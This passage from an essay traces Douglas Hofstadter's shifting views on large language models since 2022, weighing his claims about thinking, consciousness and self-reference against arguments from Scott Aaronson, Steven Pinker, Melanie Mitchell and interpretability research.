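The step from thinking to consciousness conflicts with Hofstadter's claim a year earlier that even flexible concepts would fall short of consciousness without thorough self-knowledge. In the interview he does not say that GPT-4 has such knowledge. He says that with ChatGPT it feels as if something there merits the word "I", whereas a pharmacy's automated phone line that says "I" and "gotcha" gives him no such sense. This is an impression, and in 2018 he had explained how easily fluent software produces such impressions. "Some degree" of consciousness is a weaker claim than the full self he had denied to GPT-3, so the two positions are perhaps compatible, but he does not explain how.

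His second argument is about power. The new systems know far more than he does and work far faster, taking perhaps a second to do what would take him an hour. In 2023 they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he thought they might be far more intelligent very soon. He admitted he could not say how soon. Part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. He could accept handing over to successors if the change took hundreds of years, but he saw it coming like a tidal wave.

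Speed and knowledge are not enough to justify Hofstadter's alarm. A system that does an hour's work in a second is 3,600 times as fast, but if it reasons badly, it will still reason badly at that speed. GPT-3 had also absorbed an enormous amount of text, and in 2022 Hofstadter used this to explain its hollowness.

Aaronson had defended the importance of speed in his 2022 exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He asked Pinker to imagine an AI that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity some days later. Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search hardly helps. The same kind of growth limits look-ahead search in chess. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson replied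 that his imaginary AI already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before he sped it up.

This seems right, and it shows a gap in Hofstadter's argument, because speed makes a mind formidable only if the mind is already good. He also needed the mistakes to keep disappearing, and for that he relied on the recent trend. So far, the trend has continued. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), only three years into Hofstadter's five, Aaronson writes that AIs now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge.

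He was less definite about the consequences. He thought it conceivable that the systems would destroy humanity, but did not describe how. If they did not, he thought humanity would become a very small phenomenon compared with something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He hated this thought and had it practically every day. Asked what had frightened clever people in a similar way before, he said "Fire" and added that we may already have set the forest on fire.

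Only the first of these outcomes requires machines to harm people. The second follows from the machines' superiority alone if, as Hofstadter assumes, importance depends on being the most intelligent thing around. In Aaronson's story of the sped-up Einsteins, the original humans have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the AIs produce, but they may still eat, drink and enjoy their lives. Whether such people would be insignificant is a question about value that we can't settle by making machines faster.

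In his last argument, Hofstadter returns to his older fear. LLMs made him think that the human mind might be less mysterious and less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books. He felt diminished, like "a very imperfect, flawed structure", and said it almost seemed right that humans should be eclipsed, since they forget, confuse things and contradict themselves. These are two different complaints, because forgetfulness may make people inferior to a machine without making them simple.

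The evidence for simplicity is also mixed. An LLM repeats one fairly plain design many times, which counts against Hofstadter's belief that intelligence needs something like the brain's architecture. But the finished network contains a vast number of learned connections, so it is nothing like the handful of chips he had imagined after hearing EMI. Pinker noted that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become quite good at language in three years. GPT-3's success does not explain how children learn so much from so little.

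### Thinking in one direction

It made no sense to Hofstadter that deep thinking could come out of a feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, and he would never have expected it. If an "I" depends on a system coming to represent itself, one would expect the system's activity to loop back.

1. The program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.
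2. These lists pass upwards through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. Nothing passes down to a lower layer.
3. At the top, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom.

Each round is feed-forward, as Hofstadter said, but readers of the interview soon pointed out that the fourth step makes a loop by feeding the output back in as input. The program also stores the intermediate results, or activations, for earlier tokens. Each layer can use what the same layer received before, but the program does not revise the stored results. Results computed near the top of the network can therefore reach the bottom again only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one choice carries at most about 16 bits.

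That is a narrow channel, but a model can use it many times. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two results. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a network has a hundred layers, it can perform a hundred steps in sequence for one token, and a hundred thousand over a thousand tokens. This explains much of how a one-way network can solve a long problem. It is still surprising how much such a network achieves in a single pass.

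The loop may not be a strange one. Aaronson does not count it as self-reference and calls it "just dynamical feedback". A thermostat also has feedback, since the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures, but it does not represent itself.

Aaronson's main argument is that nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, hardware or training of LLMs, although many readers of GEB, himself included, had concluded that it would be the secret of intelligence. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people, and they acquired this ability from the same training that lets them discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares them to electronic computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input, although no engineer had to add this ability. He wants to give up the idea that convincing conversational intelligence requires explicit self-reference,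 but he respects it as an important mistake.

This is a good argument against self-reference as a recipe for building AI. It is a weaker argument against GEB, because the book's central example is a system whose designers tried and failed to keep self-reference out. Aaronson grants that a strange loop might emerge in an LLM, but doubts that anyone who had not grown up on GEB would find this a useful way to think about LLMs. He also leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with self-reference.

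A model can talk about itself without knowing itself, since it can learn to describe language models from what people have written about them, just as it learns to describe volcanoes. Hofstadter's 2022 standard was more demanding because it required familiarity with one's own strengths and weaknesses. Researchers can test part of that by checking whether a model recognizes what it cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did so with 20 datasets of questions, some with unknown answers and some with false premises, and found that reasoning models still failed on unanswerable ones. Alexis Hunt, replying to Aaronson's post, was not convinced that models cannot introspect, but noted that they can easily make up an account of their own thinking. Hunt also asked how anyone can be confident that people do not do the same.

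## Whether it was a reversal, and what Hofstadter has said since

Hardly anyone noticed the interview until the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted excerpts from it on LessWrong. Gwern found it interesting because many people had treated Hofstadter as an authority when he dismissed earlier models. On 4 July 2023 a news report, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), put him among the "AI doomers". David Brooks, a columnist at *The New York Times*, saw the headline "Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk" in a newsletter and telephoned Hofstadter. His column appeared on 13 July.

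Hofstadter told Brooks that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he was jittery almost every moment of every day. He also gave a better argument than the one he had given Kim about words that track the world. He has long thought that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complex situation, and that people do this mostly by analogy. In Brooks's example, you tell him that you didn't read his column, he answers that he never wanted you to, and you think "sour grapes", ignoring nearly everything about the situation except what matters. Hofstadter said that two years earlier AI could not do this reliably, and that now it did so all the time. He no longer saw how anyone could deny that it was thinking.

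Hofstadter's research was on analogy, so this was a large concession. A year earlier he had found no concepts behind GPT-3's words. From the interview and the column alone, one would conclude that he had changed his mind about what neural networks can do.

### Two essays that do not fit

On 22 June 2023, a week before the interview appeared, *The Atlantic* published Hofstadter's *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* (2023). Indiana University had emailed its staff and students under the heading "Experiment with AI", and he was appalled that the email encouraged them to let chatbots draft their lessons, reviews and correspondence. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, these systems had not understood anything they had ingested "in the way that an intelligent human being would", and he complained that they constantly produced bizarre "word salads". Friends had recently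 sent him two ChatGPT "proofs" of Fermat's last theorem, both with errors at a middle-school level. Gwern found the contrast with the interview so drastic that a deepfake prank briefly seemed possible.

The second essay, *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI* (Hofstadter, 2023), came out on 8 July, after the interview. In it, Hofstadter describes a reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, who wanted to post the story of GEB's origin on his website. To spare Hofstadter the work, Al-Suwailem asked GPT-4 for a page titled "Why Did I Write GEB?", based on the book's 20th-anniversary edition. GPT-4 wrote in the first person about a passion for uncovering hidden connections and an "intricate tapestry of ideas".

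Hofstadter called the result "a travesty from top to bottom". The book actually began with a 32-page letter he wrote to a friend during a car trip in 1972. The first manuscript had no Bach, no Escher and no dialogues. Hofstadter added Bach after titling one oddly structured dialogue "FUGUE" on a whim, and Escher after his father said the book needed pictures. GPT-4's text included none of this history, no humour, and no mention of Achilles and the Tortoise, the characters in the dialogues. He concluded that LLMs "do not think up original ideas" and only rehash what they have absorbed.

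One page of bad prose can't support so broad a conclusion. GPT-4's answer began with an apology for being unable to access specific books, so the model presumably did not have the preface in which Hofstadter tells the story. He reprints the apology but draws no conclusion from it. A person who had not read the preface would not have known about the car trip either, though an honest person would have declined to write in the first person as Hofstadter.

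His complaint about vagueness is stronger. He says he was driven by an intense desire to explain what consciousness is. GPT-4 did mention the emergence of consciousness and the role of self-reference, but in one sentence among many equally grand ones. By the definition he gave Brooks, it had failed to put its finger on the essence of GEB.

Hofstadter also describes a different danger in this essay from the one he described to Kim. He fears that if enough people mistake fluent fabrications for authoritative statements, they will undermine the truth on which society rests. Machines can do this harm by being convincing and wrong, but they would have to be very capable to eclipse humanity.

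### A letter about recursion

Two years later he sounded even harsher. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that LLMs were becoming conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, all treating recursion as a holy grail and quoting machine-written "equations" such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening". He saw no genuine thinking in them. "The glibness is the giveaway," he wrote, and warned the reader about the ELIZA effect.

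In the interview, he had rejected the opinion that systems like ChatGPT merely bat symbols about without understanding, calling it "misleading and misled". In the letter, he writes that LLMs "glibly bat around phrases concerning anything under the sun".

Some of this conflict disappears on a close reading. Hofstadter says he finds nothing like real thinking "in what you sent me", and what such readers send him is a poor sample of what a chatbot can do. They have talked to one at length about its awakening, and it has answered in the style of the thousands of science-fiction stories in its training text. The same model may do careful work for someone asking about a plumbing problem.

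His remarks about the self are harder to reconcile. He says that being an "I" is about experiences in the physical world, and about suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death. A chatbot trained on text does not meet that condition, however well it reasons. GPT-4 did not meet it in June 2023 either, yet he felt then that something there merited the word "I". To illustrate what would persuade him, he attached a piece based on his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, about an imagined program called AMT. He mentions that every current LLM has trained on this piece, which makes it a weak test because a model can imitate AMT's voice.

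When people ask him directly whether LLMs think, Hofstadter still concedes a good deal. *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, a November article in *The New Yorker* by the programmer and writer James Somers (2025), quotes him as "mind-boggled" by what the systems do. "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way," he told Somers. This fits Aaronson's opinion that Hofstadter is too smart to deny what has happened or to invent reasons why it doesn't count, although his essay about the page GPT-4 wrote comes close to doing that.

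The larger change in Hofstadter's view of thinking since 2022 has therefore lasted, but what he said about the self in the interview looks like an exception. In June 2025 he answered emailed questions from the science writer John Horgan (2025) for *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*. He said that his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop* explains "quite clearly" what consciousness and an "I" are, so his theory of the self was evidently not among the beliefs that collapsed.

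These positions still don't fit together completely. Hofstadter told Brooks that where there is thinking there is consciousness, and that consciousness comes in degrees: a bee has less than a dog, a dog less than an infant, and an infant less than an adult. By that principle, he cannot grant that LLMs think in an alien way and also deny that they have any consciousness. He could hold that they are roughly as conscious as a bee and have no "I", but he has not said so.

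### Private fears and public scorn

Gwern did not think Hofstadter had suddenly converted. By Gwern's account, Hofstadter's doubts went back to Deep Blue and he had voiced his fears in private since at least 2014, while his published essays kept a tone of "don't worry, it can't happen". ChatGPT and GPT-4 then pushed him from one view of AI to the other.

The meeting at Google and his emails of 2022 support this, as does a detail he gave Horgan. In about 1993 Hofstadter wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether the machines that succeed humanity would count as "us" in the way that our great-great-grandchildren will. A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it again, to 2033. The year roughly shows how distant the matter seemed to him, though it isn't exactly a forecast. His first change cut the distance from about 500 years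 to about 100, apparently around the time of Deep Blue and EMI, long before any network could hold a conversation. The change he considered in 2025 would cut it from 68 years to eight, a smaller step in years but a larger one in proportion.

Gwern's contrast between private and public is less convincing. Hofstadter's letter to the believing reader was private, and it is as scornful as anything he has published. In his public essay about his university, he called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society". His tone seems to depend more on what he is responding to. He finds the output hollow when somebody shows him machine-written text or tells him to use a chatbot, but he is frightened when somebody asks him where AI is going. He can hold both attitudes without hypocrisy, because next year's model may write well even if this year's writes badly.

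However, GPT-4 also changed Hofstadter's views, besides making him voice ones he already held. In 2014 he was still "very skeptical" of Kurzweil's Singularity. When Horgan later asked whether an explosion of intelligence was approaching, he answered that it was "very possible", and that humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas next to the successors it had designed. He was still as frightened as he had told Brooks he was, but now he feared all of AI and its "unstoppable momentum". He compared humanity to a driver who enters a fog bank and presses harder on the accelerator as the fog thickens, shouting "Wheee!" until the fatal crash.

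### Mitchell's disagreement

Melanie Mitchell had heard these fears for decades but did not share them. In November 2022 she described Hofstadter as "obviously disturbed" by LLMs and, like many people, unsure what to think. She had never worried much about the Singularity because she did not expect people to reproduce intelligence soon. Neither software nor our understanding of how intelligence works in living things followed Kurzweil's exponential curve for hardware.

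That argument assumes that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. LLMs are evidence against this. Their makers made them more capable by using more hardware and more text, and Hofstadter complains that nobody on Earth can explain how the resulting systems behave.

Mitchell still does not share Hofstadter's view. In Quanta Magazine's podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do and how to measure machine cognition better. She also talked with Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, about an AI test that both had once liked but now had mixed feelings about.

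Her position is closer to Hofstadter's "somewhat alien" thinking than their different moods suggest. It does little to ease the fear that machines will surpass people, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing like him. But it could ease his older fear that the mind is shallow, because if LLMs work very differently from people, finding that an LLM is simple would be only weak evidence that people are.

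### Is an LLM a simple mechanism?

Aaronson thinks that conversational intelligence was achieved by a method that would have seemed "far too cheap and simple" from the outlook of GEB. The training rule is simple. The network guesses the next token, and the training program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the connections slightly so that the guess would have been better. Somers compares this to a hiker who finds the valley by always stepping downhill.

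Such a simple rule can produce more than parroting because good prediction amounts to compression. If a network gives the correct next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore shorten the record of the text, and often the way to shorten it most is to find the rule behind the text. A file with every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 lines and fills about ten megabytes, but a program of under a hundred characters can print all of it, because the program can add. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Aaronson argues that LLMs have vindicated the old ideas that linked intelligence to prediction and compression, and not the ones about self-reference.

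A network trained by this rule learns something far from simple. GPT-3 has 175 billion learned parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the code that trains such a network can be millions of times smaller. Somers reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, is one six-hundredth the size of its training text. It is too small to hold most of that text word for word, so much of what it stores must be regularities in the text. The number of parameters is only an upper limit on how complex the learned skill is, since a smaller network might do as well. Still, if conversation needed only a handful of tricks, researchers would probably have written them down in the decades they spent trying.

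A brain also develops from fairly short instructions. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits each it holds some 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the brain's perhaps hundred trillion connections, so growth and experience have to supply the rest. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the mind is shallow. A short recipe for an LLM should not trivialize the mind either, especially since the recipe needs text that people wrote. That text has to be counted among the things that produced the LLM, as Chopin's mazurkas had to be counted in the case of EMI.

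LLMs are stronger evidence against the complexity premise, because their architecture is much simpler than a brain's. Hofstadter can keep the premise only by arguing that they still lack full human intelligence, which becomes harder to defend as they improve.

Researchers can also examine what training has produced. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic paper that Somers describes, traces how groups of artificial neurons work together in the company's model Claude. Each group, called a feature, stands for something like a concept, and features link into circuits that carry out computations. When Claude has to complete a rhyming couplet, one circuit first computes a possible last word for the new line, and Claude then writes the line towards it. The researchers counted this as planning, although the model produces one token at a time. In another experiment, somebody turned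 up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude suggested a chocolate cake with "1/4 cup dry fog". The feature therefore influences what Claude writes.

Any mechanical explanation of a mind will break it down into parts that do not look like a mind. Hofstadter argued in GEB that a self can arise from such parts, so by his own reasoning a model is not shallow just because it consists of circuits that one could call tricks. The Princeton neuroscientist Kenneth Norman warns against concluding too much in the other direction. He told Somers that some people have gone from real scepticism to "totally dropping their shields", and that many things remain to be worked out.

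There is some evidence that the likeness to human thought is more than superficial. In *Sparse Distributed Memory* (1988), Pentti Kanerva, an old friend of Hofstadter's who wrote the text editor he used for GEB, proposed that the brain stores memories as points in a space of very many dimensions, so that an experience that lands near an old one calls it to mind. LLMs also turn words into points in such a space. In a classic example, if you start at "Paris", subtract "France" and add "Italy", the nearest word is "Rome". Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that the core mathematics of today's LLMs closely approximates Kanerva's model. This does not prove that brains work that way, since Kanerva's model is itself a hypothesis.

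In 1988 the idea of a fairly simple mechanism for memory delighted Hofstadter and did not threaten him. He wrote in the foreword to Kanerva's book that Kanerva's research was the first to let him glimpse how the brain works as a whole. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao still feels much as he did then. Asked what ChatGPT has taught her, she said that it "radically demystifies thinking".

At the end of Somers's article, which *The case for AI thinking* (2025) reproduces, Hofstadter says that current AI research "confirms a lot of my ideas" but takes away from the beauty of what humanity is. He says the mechanisms of creativity were a holy grail for him when he was much younger, "but now I want it to remain a mystery."
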